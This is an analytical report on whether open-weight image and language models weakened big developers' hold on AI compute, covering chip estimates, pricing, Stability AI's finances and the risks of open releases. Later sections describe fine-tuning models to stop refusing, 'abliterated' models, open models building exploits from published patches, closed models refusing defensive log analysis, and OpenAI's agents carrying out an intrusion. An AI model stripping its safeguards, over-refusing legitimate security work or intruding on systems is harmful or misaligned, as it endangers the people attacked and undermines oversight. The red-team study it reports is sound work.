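Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Elsewhere it gives slightly lower figures, with the share rising from 60 percent to about two-thirds.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, more than any other company, mostly in chips of its own design. Chinese companies combined held just over 5 percent, and their share had been falling. Epoch leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad, so China's real access is greater.

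These are estimates, built from company accounts, analysts' reports and chip sales. Epoch converts every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s by comparing peak speeds, which ignores differences in how well the chips do particular work. It counts only the leading data-centre AI chips, so the totals exclude the gaming cards that people use for Stable Diffusion. It also credits rented chips to their owners, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use.

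Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five best-supplied AI developers had available in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (likely range) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72) | Amazon, Google |
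| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64) | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70) | SpaceX |

Together the five had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 16 million were in operation worldwide, which puts their share a little under 40 percent. The rest went to other language models, systems that choose advertisements and posts, scientific software, and image and audio generation, among other uses.

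In 2022, Stability AI had 4,200 A100s, equivalent to about 1,300 H100s. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 17 times as many two years later. At full speed, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done all the computing for the first Stable Diffusion in under two minutes. Anthropic's fleet at that time could have done 10²⁶ FLOP in about a day, or in three days at a third of full speed. A developer with that much compute does not need most of it for any one final training run. The rest goes to experiments, earlier versions and serving customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

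This is why Anthropic's rivals are not on an equal footing with it, despite the modest training totals that Kaplan disclosed. backslashN worried that these totals were bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough to train a dangerous model. That is a reasonable worry about a group that already knows the method, but a group that still has to find it also needs compute for failed attempts.

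### Whether free image models moved any of it

The five largest owners of computing power increased their share during the two years in which Black Forest Labs released Flux and Alibaba released Qwen-Image and Z-Image. Their share might have grown even faster without open image models, so the trend alone doesn't show whether the models had an effect. The amount of computing power used for image generation is better evidence, because it limits how much difference these models could have made.

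If OpenAI's 4 billion images a week each took the 1.75 seconds measured on an A100, generating them would keep about 11,600 A100s busy, or roughly 3,700 H100-equivalents. That is about 0.2 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 and 0.02 percent of the world's. OpenAI's models may well be much larger than the one tested, and if each image took ten times as much compute, the shares would be 2 percent and 0.2 percent. Even if every OpenAI user had switched to generating images at home with a free model, the effect on anyone's share of the world's chips would have been too small to see in Epoch's estimates.

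Training adds little more. Training a thousand models the size of Z-Image in one year would have taken about 36,000 H800s running continuously, another 0.2 percent of the world total. Video takes far more compute than still pictures, so open video models could matter more, but no comparable figures exist for them.

China's position also suggests that chip ownership has not decided who makes open image models. Chinese companies own about a twentieth of the world's AI compute, yet Alibaba and Tencent have published some of the leading open models. A country or company with a small share of the chips can still compete in image generation, which benefits people who want many developers to choose from. It also makes image models a poor test of whether open release can break concentrated control of compute, because that control was never very strong in this field.

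Chip owners may affect open image developers more than those developers affect them. Epoch AI reports that the rental price of a chip-hour rose about 30 percent in the early months of 2026, most likely because OpenAI and Anthropic were renting so much. The same increase would raise the cost of training Z-Image from $628,000 to about $816,000. In an illustrative example from Epoch, the two companies start with a fifth of the world's compute, expand a third faster than everyone else each year, and have about 80 percent within five years. Epoch doubts that the pace can last, but a small developer that rents by the hour would be affected long before the two companies reached that share.

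The companies that sell and rent out chips have shown no sign of fearing open weights, and several signed the July 2026 letter supporting open weights. Nvidia made the A100s used to train Stable Diffusion, the H800s used to train Z-Image and the gaming card on which Black Forest Labs timed FLUX 3 Image Klein. Someone who switches from a hosted service to a free model at home stops using a cloud company's chips, but probably buys an Nvidia chip to replace them.

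Free image models could still have reduced the concentration of compute indirectly, by taking away income that the largest developers would have spent on chips. This would require image generation to account for a far larger share of those developers' income than of their computing power.

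## What open image models did to the business of the largest developers

Free image models could noticeably reduce what OpenAI or Google spends on chips only if images had brought in a large part of those companies' income, and if the free models took many paying customers or forced prices down.

### DALL·E 2 and its free rival

In July 2022, a month before Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, OpenAI gave each new DALL·E 2 user 50 free prompts in the first month and 15 in each later month. Additional prompts cost $15 for 115, and each produced four pictures, so a picture cost about 3.3 cents.

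OpenAI kept this price when it dropped the waiting list on 28 September, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E is Now Available to Everyone* (2022). Stable Diffusion had been free for five weeks by then. In November OpenAI let developers build DALL·E 2 into their own apps, at 2 cents a picture according to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*. That was about 40 percent less than the earlier price, but developers were buying in bulk and got no website or free prompts, so the lower price may have had nothing to do with Stable Diffusion.

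Free models may have had more effect on who could use DALL·E 2. VentureBeat linked the end of its waiting list to the arrival of more accessible rivals, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Midjourney was a hosted service that had opened to the public in mid-July. The AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge attributed the end of the list partly to the trend towards open source. OpenAI instead credited the better filters and misuse detection that months of use had helped it build.

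It is unclear from the dates whether the release of Stable Diffusion led OpenAI to end its waiting list for DALL-E 2. OpenAI was already widening access quickly before anyone could legally download Stable Diffusion, so the waiting list would probably have ended soon anyway. Competition may have brought the date forward by some weeks, but part of that competition came from Midjourney, which did not publish its weights.

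Use of DALL·E 2 also kept growing, from more than 2 million pictures a day in late September to over 4 million by early November, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). Opening the service to everyone explains much of that growth, but people were clearly not leaving it in large numbers for free models they could download.

### The gap in quality

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, shows people two pictures made from the same prompt, without naming the models, and asks which they prefer. It turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Its table from late September 2026 gives release dates for 165 models, so one can work out which hosted and open models were best at earlier times.

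| Date | Best hosted model | Best open-weight model | Hosted lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | DALL·E 2 (542) | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (548) | −6 |
| December 2023 | Midjourney v6 (874) | SDXL (677) | 197 |
| August 2024 | FLUX.1 pro (890) | FLUX.1 dev (841) | 49 |
| April 2025 | GPT Image 1 (1,010) | ByteDance's Infinity 8B (874) | 136 |
| December 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 (1,105) | FLUX.2 dev (1,000) | 105 |
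| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (1,195) | Qwen Image 2.1 (1,035) | 160 |

The first row makes the open model look better than it should, because the table has no Midjourney version from 2022. Since then, hosted models' lead has widened and narrowed with no clear trend towards zero. At a lead of 160 points, people would choose the hosted model's picture about 72 percent of the time. In August 2024, when both models came from Black Forest Labs, the figure was about 57 percent.

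The sources agree that hosted models are ahead of open ones, but the exact gaps are not very reliable. In the June 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's table, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 led the best open model, Nvidia's Cosmos3, by 109 points. By September the same two models were 178 points apart, on what seems to be a revised scale. On Arena (2026), a separate leaderboard, OpenAI's best model led Tencent's, the highest-placed model that was not proprietary, by 88 points in January.

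Another measure of the gap is how long a hosted model stays ahead of every model people can download. DALL·E 3 came out in September 2023, and an open model, Playground v2.5, had the same rating by February 2024. Midjourney v6 kept its lead for 14 months. FLUX.2 dev came within ten points of GPT Image 1 after seven months, but ten months after Google released Nano Banana Pro, no open model was close to it. A company with a leading image model has therefore had between five months and more than a year to sell something nobody could get for free.

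### What a picture costs

OpenAI's price for its best pictures has risen about tenfold since 2022. Artificial Analysis lists a picture at 2 cents with DALL·E 2, 4 cents with DALL·E 3 and 17 cents with GPT Image 1 on its high setting. GPT Image 2.5 on its maximum setting costs 21 cents. The later pictures are much better, and customers can choose cheaper settings, but free models haven't stopped OpenAI from charging more for its best pictures.

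Pictures of a given quality have become far cheaper. DALL·E 3's high-definition version cost 8 cents a picture in 2023. Less than a year later, Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 schnell, an open model with a slightly higher rating, and charges 0.3 cents a picture for it through its own service. FLUX.2 dev nearly matches GPT Image 1 and costs 1.2 cents a picture, compared with 17 cents for GPT Image 1. Someone who needs a newsletter illustration and doesn't mind last year's quality can pay almost nothing or run an open model at home.

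Open models are not the only reason prices fell. Meta's Muse Image, a hosted model, costs 1 cent a picture and has a higher rating than any open model in the September table. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to sell pictures cheaply. Large companies would probably have cut prices for ordinary pictures to compete with one another even if Stability AI had never released a model.

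There is much better evidence that free weights make sellers of the *same* model compete. Ideogram charges 6 cents per image for Ideogram 4.0, whose weights anyone can download. Fal, a company that runs other developers' models, sells a faster version for 0.75 cents, rated only 20 points lower. It also sells a fast version of FLUX.2 dev for 0.5 cents, less than half of what Black Forest Labs charges for the original.

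Supporters of open release predicted this kind of price competition, but the hosting company Fal is undercutting Ideogram and Black Forest Labs, the developers that published their weights. Both require businesses to pay for a licence, so they may recover some of the lost revenue. OpenAI doesn't face this competition from rival hosts, because nobody else can run its models without its permission.

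### How much of the income comes from pictures

Neither OpenAI nor Google seems to have published what share of its income comes from image generation, but we can set a rough upper limit on OpenAI's image income for 2022. If users had paid the full 3.3 cents for each of the 4 million pictures they made every day in November, the company would have earned about $130,000 a day, or $48 million a year. It must have earned much less, since people made many of them with free prompts.

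Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues (2023) report in *The Openness of AI* that OpenAI was projecting revenue of $200 million for 2023, that one estimate put its 2022 losses at $540 million, and that Microsoft made a new investment of $10 billion in January 2023. Image generation could perhaps have brought in as much as a fifth of OpenAI's revenue at that time. But even if free models had taken all of that income, the loss would have been less than half a percent of what Microsoft had just agreed to invest.

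The same calculation is useless for 2026. At 4 billion pictures a week, OpenAI would earn $2.3 billion a year if it charged 1.1 cents a picture, the price of its cheap GPT Image 1 Mini, and $44 billion if it charged 21 cents. Most people who make pictures in ChatGPT probably pay a monthly subscription or nothing at all. OpenAI would lose revenue to free image models if subscribers cancelled because they could make pictures elsewhere, and no outsider knows how many would.

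Anthropic provides better evidence. It has none of the 165 models on Artificial Analysis' list, yet Epoch AI estimates that it had more than two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. A company evidently does not need income from images to get chips on the largest scale. Midjourney, which is best known for its pictures, is not among the five developers with the most compute. This evidence is indirect, because OpenAI could still depend on images more than Anthropic does, but it suggests that heavy dependence is unlikely.

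Suppose that pictures bring in 5 percent of a developer's income, that free models take half of that, and that the developer cuts its spending on chips in proportion. It then has 2.5 percent less compute than it would have had. How long that sets the developer back depends on how fast its compute is growing:

delay in years = −ln(1 − share lost) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in two years, or about fourfold a year, so the delay would be less than a week. If images brought in 20 percent of income and free models again took half of that, the delay would be about four weeks. These shares are invented, but they would have to be implausibly large for free image models to delay the most advanced AI by even a few months. The calculation also assumes that chip budgets follow income, whereas in 2023 OpenAI was spending its investors' money.

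### Stability AI's bills

Free models cost the large developers little but Stability AI a great deal. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that Stability AI's revenue was about $1.5 million in 2022 and $8 million in 2023. An October 2023 company forecast obtained by Forbes showed $11 million of revenue for the year against $153 million of costs, of which $99 million was for compute and $54 million for staff, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil*. The compute alone would have used up almost all of the $101 million that investors had put in a year earlier.

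Stability AI, which had released Stable Diffusion for free, stopped paying some of its bills. Data Center Dynamics reports that it underpaid Amazon by $1 million for July 2023 and did not plan to pay the $7 million it owed for August. It also owed Google $1 million and CoreWeave $600,000. To raise money, it planned to resell computing power, much of which it rented from others. It expected this to bring in $139 million in 2024, or 98 percent of its revenue, and everything else, including its models, to bring in about $3 million.

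Some of the compute reached people who could not have afforded it. Slashdot, citing The Register, reports an outside researcher's estimate that one project received at least $2.5 million worth over four months. By giving compute away, Stability AI spread access to it in a way that its free weights did not, but only while the company could rent the chips.

Late in 2023 Intel agreed to invest $50 million in Stability AI, which had committed to spend most of it on access to Intel's hardware, according to sources in *Lightspeed and Coatue back GenAI unicorn Stability AI in fresh funding round* (Nicol-Schwarz, 2024). Forbes found that Intel had paid only $20 million. In December Stability AI began charging businesses a monthly subscription for its most advanced models. Emad Mostaque said in OpenUK's *A Fireside Chat* that small developers, academics and non-commercial users would still get open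 models. He resigned in March 2024, after investors had spent months trying to remove him (Fortune, 2024).

New investors rescued the company in June. According to BusinessCloud, cloud providers and other suppliers reportedly agreed to forgive $100 million that it owed and release it from up to $300 million in future commitments. This is perhaps the clearest case of an open image developer costing chip owners money, though they kept the chips and could rent them to others.

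The next month, Stability AI's *License Update* made its newer models free for anyone with yearly revenue of up to $1 million and required larger businesses to buy a licence for commercial use. It also admitted that the company's latest open model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, had disappointed users, partly because it drew bodies badly. By the end of 2024 the company had no debt, and Sacra estimates that it earned $50 million that year.

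Stability AI has since moved towards entertainment. In August it announced that it had raised another $76 million from investors including Electronic Arts, three large music companies and the investment arm of the chipmaker AMD (Stability AI, 2026). It still publishes weights for music models, but its best image model on Artificial Analysis' list, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, dates from October 2024 and is 196 points behind Alibaba's open model.

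Stability AI's difficulties had causes other than open release. The company failed to close deals with Samsung, Snap and Canva, the core team behind Stable Diffusion left, and Mostaque conceded that it had not concentrated on revenue until late 2023. It was also paying to develop audio, video and language models. The evidence that publishing weights ruined the company is therefore weak, but there is better evidence that giving away a popular model does not by itself pay for the next one. A former employee quoted by OSnews said that the company may not have profited but "the broader ecosystem benefitted in a huge, huge way".

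### Black Forest Labs sells what it gives away

Robin Rombach and Andreas Blattmann, who had helped design Stable Diffusion, founded Black Forest Labs in 2024 with a clearer plan for making money. "Open source is just a very good way of extending a funnel," Blattmann told Lazarus (2026) in *The AI startup that has quietly become one of Europe's most valuable*. People can download a model for free, try it and adapt it. A large company that wants to put the model into a product has to buy a licence or pay for each picture through Black Forest Labs' own service. Rombach said that income was split roughly evenly between licences and the service.

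Black Forest Labs decides separately how much to give away with each model. The licence for the 4-billion-weight version of FLUX.2 klein allows any commercial use, while businesses must pay to use the 9-billion version (The Decoder's *Flux 2 small brings AI image generation and editing*). The company also sells images made with FLUX 3 Image Klein, from 0.9 cents each, to customers who don't want to run the model themselves.

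Sacra estimates that the company was earning at a rate of $96 million a year by August 2025, about nine times what Stability AI had forecast for 2023. In September it signed a multiyear, $140 million contract with Meta, and in December investors valued it at $3.25 billion. These figures are estimates or come from private deals, but they are good evidence that a small company can publish weights and still make money, provided it keeps something to sell.

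The Meta contract also moved money from one of the largest owners of chips to a small developer of open models, as supporters of open release hope will happen. But Meta was buying image technology, not losing customers to it. Less than a year later it released Muse Image, which has a higher rating than any Black Forest Labs model in the September table.

Some of the money then goes back to the chip industry. Nvidia has invested in Black Forest Labs, which trained FLUX 3 Image Klein on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia helped prepare versions of the model that run on its gaming cards. Black Forest Labs is also moving into more demanding work. The FLUX 3 family includes models for video and for predicting a robot's actions, and the company says it used more compute and data to train them together.

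### Why large companies publish image models

Stability AI made most of the leading open models in 2022 and 2023, but larger companies have since taken over much of that role. Alibaba, Tencent and Nvidia made five of the ten highest-rated open models in September 2026. Ideogram made two, and Black Forest Labs, Fal and the Chinese developer InclusionAI made one each. Fal's is an altered version of Black Forest Labs' model.

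Nvidia's obvious motive is to sell chips. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-Image, wanted to show that competitive models can be built without Nvidia chips. *Refining Words in Pictures* reports Z.ai's claim that GLM-Image was the first open model of its kind trained entirely on Chinese hardware, using Huawei chips. Z.ai did not disclose how many chips it used or for how long, so outsiders can't tell whether the chips were efficient.

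Alibaba and Tencent both run cloud services, so free models can bring them customers who need servers to run the models on. Publishing weights may also win users abroad who would hesitate to send their pictures to a Chinese company's servers. These motives are guesses, but they are consistent with what Alibaba has withheld. In July 2026 it released Qwen-Image-3.0 as a hosted model, at 3 cents a picture, and two months later it published the weights of Qwen Image 2.1, which is rated 41 points lower. Tencent had not published the weights of its newest model, HunyuanImage 3.5, by September either, but the model was still a preview and the company may publish them later.

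Companies with other income can keep giving models away for much longer than Stability AI could. That helps anyone who wants a free model but hurts small developers that sell pictures.

The top of the image market has also become more concentrated since 2024. In August 2024, the three leading companies on Artificial Analysis' list were Black Forest Labs, Ideogram and Midjourney, all small. *Image Generators in the Arena* describes an earlier 2024 ranking in which Midjourney and Stability AI held the first two places and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 was a distant third. By September 2026, the 17 hosted models rated above the best open one all came from seven large companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceXAI, Alibaba and ByteDance.

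The largest developers are still spending to keep their lead. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 points over a model Microsoft released two months earlier. The lead could come from greater compute, better data or the language models these companies can combine with their image generators. Open release seems unlikely to have caused it, but four years of free models did not prevent it.

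### Money and users drawn into AI

Open release could also have strengthened the largest developers by making investors and the public more enthusiastic about AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Stability AI raises $101M in new funding* (2022) reports that investors valued Stability AI at $1 billion in October 2022, two months after Stable Diffusion came out, and that more than 200,000 developers had downloaded the model. By comparison, a typical start-up raising its first round is worth about $12 million. Picciano's *A Coming-Out Party for Stable Diffusion Image Generator and Generative A.I* reproduces a New York Times report on the company's party in San Francisco, which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin attended. The reporter saw the party as the arrival of a new AI boom. Also in October 2022, Stability AI reposted an article from The Information about venture capitalists chasing deals in AI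 that makes art, video and writing.

Investors were also excited about hosted models, since DALL·E 2 had appeared in April and Midjourney in July, so it is impossible to say how much of the boom Stable Diffusion caused. Its release must have accounted for most of Stability AI's sudden rise in value, but its link to the largest developers' budgets is much weaker. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and it invested $10 billion two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had reached a million users in five days. Microsoft would very probably have made the second investment without Stable Diffusion.

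A boom in start-ups can still help the companies that own the chips. Stability AI's expected compute bill for 2023 was nearly as large as the amount it had raised in autumn 2022. When AMD and Nvidia invest in developers of open image models, they may expect some of that money to come back as sales.

Open image models are unlikely to have had a large effect on the largest developers' business, because image generation takes so little of those developers' compute. Open models also can't have added much to chipmakers' sales, except perhaps sales of gaming cards.

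### Free research for large companies

Large companies can read everything that open developers publish, test their models and build on them. In February 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released SDXL Lightning, a faster version of Stability AI's SDXL. SDXL Lightning is rated 42 points higher than the original and costs 0.19 cents a picture, about a fifth of the price. Stability AI had paid to train the model that ByteDance improved, but ByteDance published its version too, so everyone else also benefited.

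OpenAI and Google can study FLUX or Qwen Image in as much detail as they like, while Black Forest Labs and Alibaba can see only the pictures that hosted models such as GPT Image and Nano Banana produce. Large companies also have more engineers to try out new methods and more chips to apply them at full scale. Openly shared research can therefore widen the gap between large and small developers even as it helps both.

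The largest developers don't say which published ideas went into their current models, so how much they have gained in this way is unknown. They could also have learned many of those ideas from papers, without the released weights.

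## What open language models show

Open image models could hardly have changed how much computing power the largest developers buy, because image generation uses so little of it. Language models are a better test of the effects of open release, because OpenAI and Anthropic have built their businesses on them and people fear that criminals will use them to break into computer systems or make biological weapons. Developers have also been arguing about whether to publish language models since 2019, three years before Stable Diffusion came out.

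### GPT-2 and the misuse that OpenAI expected

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email and fill social media with automated abuse. It published the second version in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

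*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did in those nine months. The researchers divided possible abusers into people with little skill, programmers who could build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. They then watched forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. A few people there discussed misusing GPT-2, probably because of the press coverage in February, but most of them understood little about the technology, and the discussion had died down by May. The researchers found nobody writing code to misuse the model. They could not watch criminal gangs or governments in the same way.

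Other people could also reproduce the model. Students at Brown University published a similar one, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded EleutherAI, made his own version but decided not to publish it after talking to researchers. By November, Solaiman and colleagues thought that motivated people could reproduce the largest version whether or not OpenAI released it.

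OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2, mainly because getting convincing messages out of it still took a lot of human supervision. Delaying the release did little harm, though, and the company could only learn how people would behave by watching them. Solaiman and colleagues also warned that an easy interface could let people with no skill abuse the technology, citing an early deepfake app. Roughly the same thing happened with Stable Diffusion three years later.

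### The LLaMA leak

Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023, was much more capable than GPT-2. Within about two weeks, hobbyists had it running at a practical speed on a MacBook and, too slowly to be useful, on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny cheap computer. One developer published code that could fine-tune it in hours on a single gaming graphics card. Researchers from several universities then trained Vicuna, a chatbot based on LLaMA, for about $300. People had done much the same with Stable Diffusion in its first weeks.

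Users also removed safeguards from later open language models, as users of image models had done. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which means that someone has suppressed the model's tendency to refuse requests. This is much weaker evidence of harm than the number of celebrity adapters on Civitai, because an adapter trained on an actress's face has few uses besides making pictures of her, whereas someone may want a chatbot that never refuses requests so that they can write crime novels.

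### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could, a process Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

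The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It soon refused almost no unsafe requests and did as well as before on general tests. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to find mistakes in laboratory instructions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

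The biology training worked fairly well, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The model beat o3, a hosted OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1. The hacking training had very little effect. The model failed every simulated network attack unless the researchers gave it hints, and they estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them.

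According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model fell short of "High" capability, the company's threshold for serious concern. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives a novice real help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI also found that another open model already did as well or nearly as well on most of the biology tests.

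OpenAI was judging its own product, but if anything the comparison overstated the risk of gpt-oss relative to rival open models, because the researchers did not give those models the same malicious training. The bigger weakness is that the baseline was other open models. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each added only a little. The same problem arises when a reviewer compares each new image model with the last one. The researchers also found that halving the biology material in the training data made no clear difference, although more thorough filtering has worked better in other experiments.

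An image developer could run a test like this for very little money. The test would imitate an attacker with 20 photographs and a gaming graphics card.

### Open models in cyberattacks and defence

By 2026 hacking had become the main worry about open language models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on short hacking tasks and simulated attacks against whole networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. During most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI sees the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get something similar.

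Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, went further. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together, and NIST, the US standards agency, published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the figures.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
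|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on building attacks from 41 known browser flaws | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result applies best to small, badly protected companies. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. They did not need to do this for Kimi K3, which helped with the attacks without objecting. SaferAI, a non-profit, similarly found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or risky biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

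The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code for a security fix before every user receives the update. In October, Ament, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026) that a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Attackers could use this method against people who have not yet updated. The result weakens the usual argument that publishing a security flaw helps defenders most, because the published fix showed where the flaw was.

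It is much less clear that criminals have used open models to do great damage. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked in April, when the company said it was too dangerous to release widely. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and more than a month after its release he could see little public evidence of change. A rush of announcements about critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it. Defenders often find the flaws that are announced, and finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Nobody has shown how many of the October flaws were found with open models, so they cannot yet settle the argument.

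Defenders have also benefited from open models. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face's staff had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), GLM-5.2 analysed the log in hours instead of the usual days, and the company ran the model on its own machines so that stolen passwords and other secrets would not leave them. Closed models had refused to do the same work, but Hugging Face said this was not an argument against their safeguards.

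OpenAI's own agents had carried out that intrusion, not a criminal using downloaded weights. In ordinary security work, the firm Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 was slightly better than Anthropic's coding tool at detecting one common kind of flaw, and that it cost about 17 cents per flaw found (SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*). An attacker could run the same search for the same price, but the software's owner can fix the flaws the model finds.

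Hosting still gives developers a way to detect and stop misuse that open release does not. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that people were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported their accounts. Moonshot would have no way to detect similar use of its open models on servers it doesn't run.

### The "no moat" memo

The argument that free models would weaken the largest developers came partly from inside Google. In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer there, circulated a document arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning a lasting advantage over competitors (Fortune, 2023). A month later Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, though they said they disagreed with it.

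Sernau took Stable Diffusion as the precedent for open language models. Because anyone could adapt it, he wrote, volunteers had given it interfaces, marketplaces and links to other products that OpenAI's DALL·E never had, and DALL·E had become "increasingly irrelevant". He expected the same to happen with language models now that people had LLaMA and could fine-tune it for about $100. He thought customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and that small models that thousands of people could improve would overtake giant ones. He therefore argued that Google should publish some of its own smaller models and try to lead the volunteers.

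He was right about the volunteers but wrong about what would follow, even for images, where OpenAI had the highest-rated model by September 2026.

The forecast was less accurate for language models. Sernau thought the best open models were already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". SemiAnalysis, the newsletter that had published the memo, later compared models on four tests. Meta's Llama 2, from July 2023, got a combined score of 39.9, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the kind of model then behind the free ChatGPT. No open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. Small models have not displaced giant ones either. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than 200 times as many as the 13-billion-weight models that Sernau admired.

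A weaker version of the prediction has held up. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card performed as well as the best models from a year or less before (*Open-weight models*). Many customers will still pay for the newest models.

### Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot

Sernau named Meta as the one clear winner because outsiders were improving its model for free. Meta adopted the idea as policy. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an open letter that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed models as it had depended on Apple's phones. He added that giving models away would not hurt Meta's income, since it did not make its money by selling access to them. Image developers such as Nvidia and Alibaba have similar reasons to release their models.

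Meta later lost much of this unpaid help as developers moved to Alibaba's Qwen. The share of new adapted models based on Llama fell from about 40 percent in late 2023 to around 10 percent in March 2026, according to ATOM project figures reported by the newsletter Technically. Meta still offers some open models and signed the July 2026 letter, but it keeps newer models such as Muse Image on its own servers, and by December the leading American open language model came from Amazon. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a Meta researcher quoted in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, said that a few researchers usually decide on open releases at big companies, and "it can change next week".

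In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, by Epoch AI's calculation. Investors briefly believed that free weights would cut demand for chips, reasoning that if so little computing was enough, the large developers had ordered far too many. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on 27 January, reducing the company's value by almost $600 billion.

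AI developers kept buying computing hardware as open language models came out. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold over two years that included the releases of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek's success may even have led some developers to spend more, because it showed how quickly a rival could catch up.

The next shock was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet*, wrote that China no longer lagged behind the best American models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated the lag at four months or more, most likely six, and thought that K3's size explained many of its gains. Moonshot soon had so many customers that it paused new subscriptions. It did not plan to publish the weights until 27 July, so at first customers could use the model only through Moonshot.

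### How far behind open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured, for each major open model, the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well and the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open model | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
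| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

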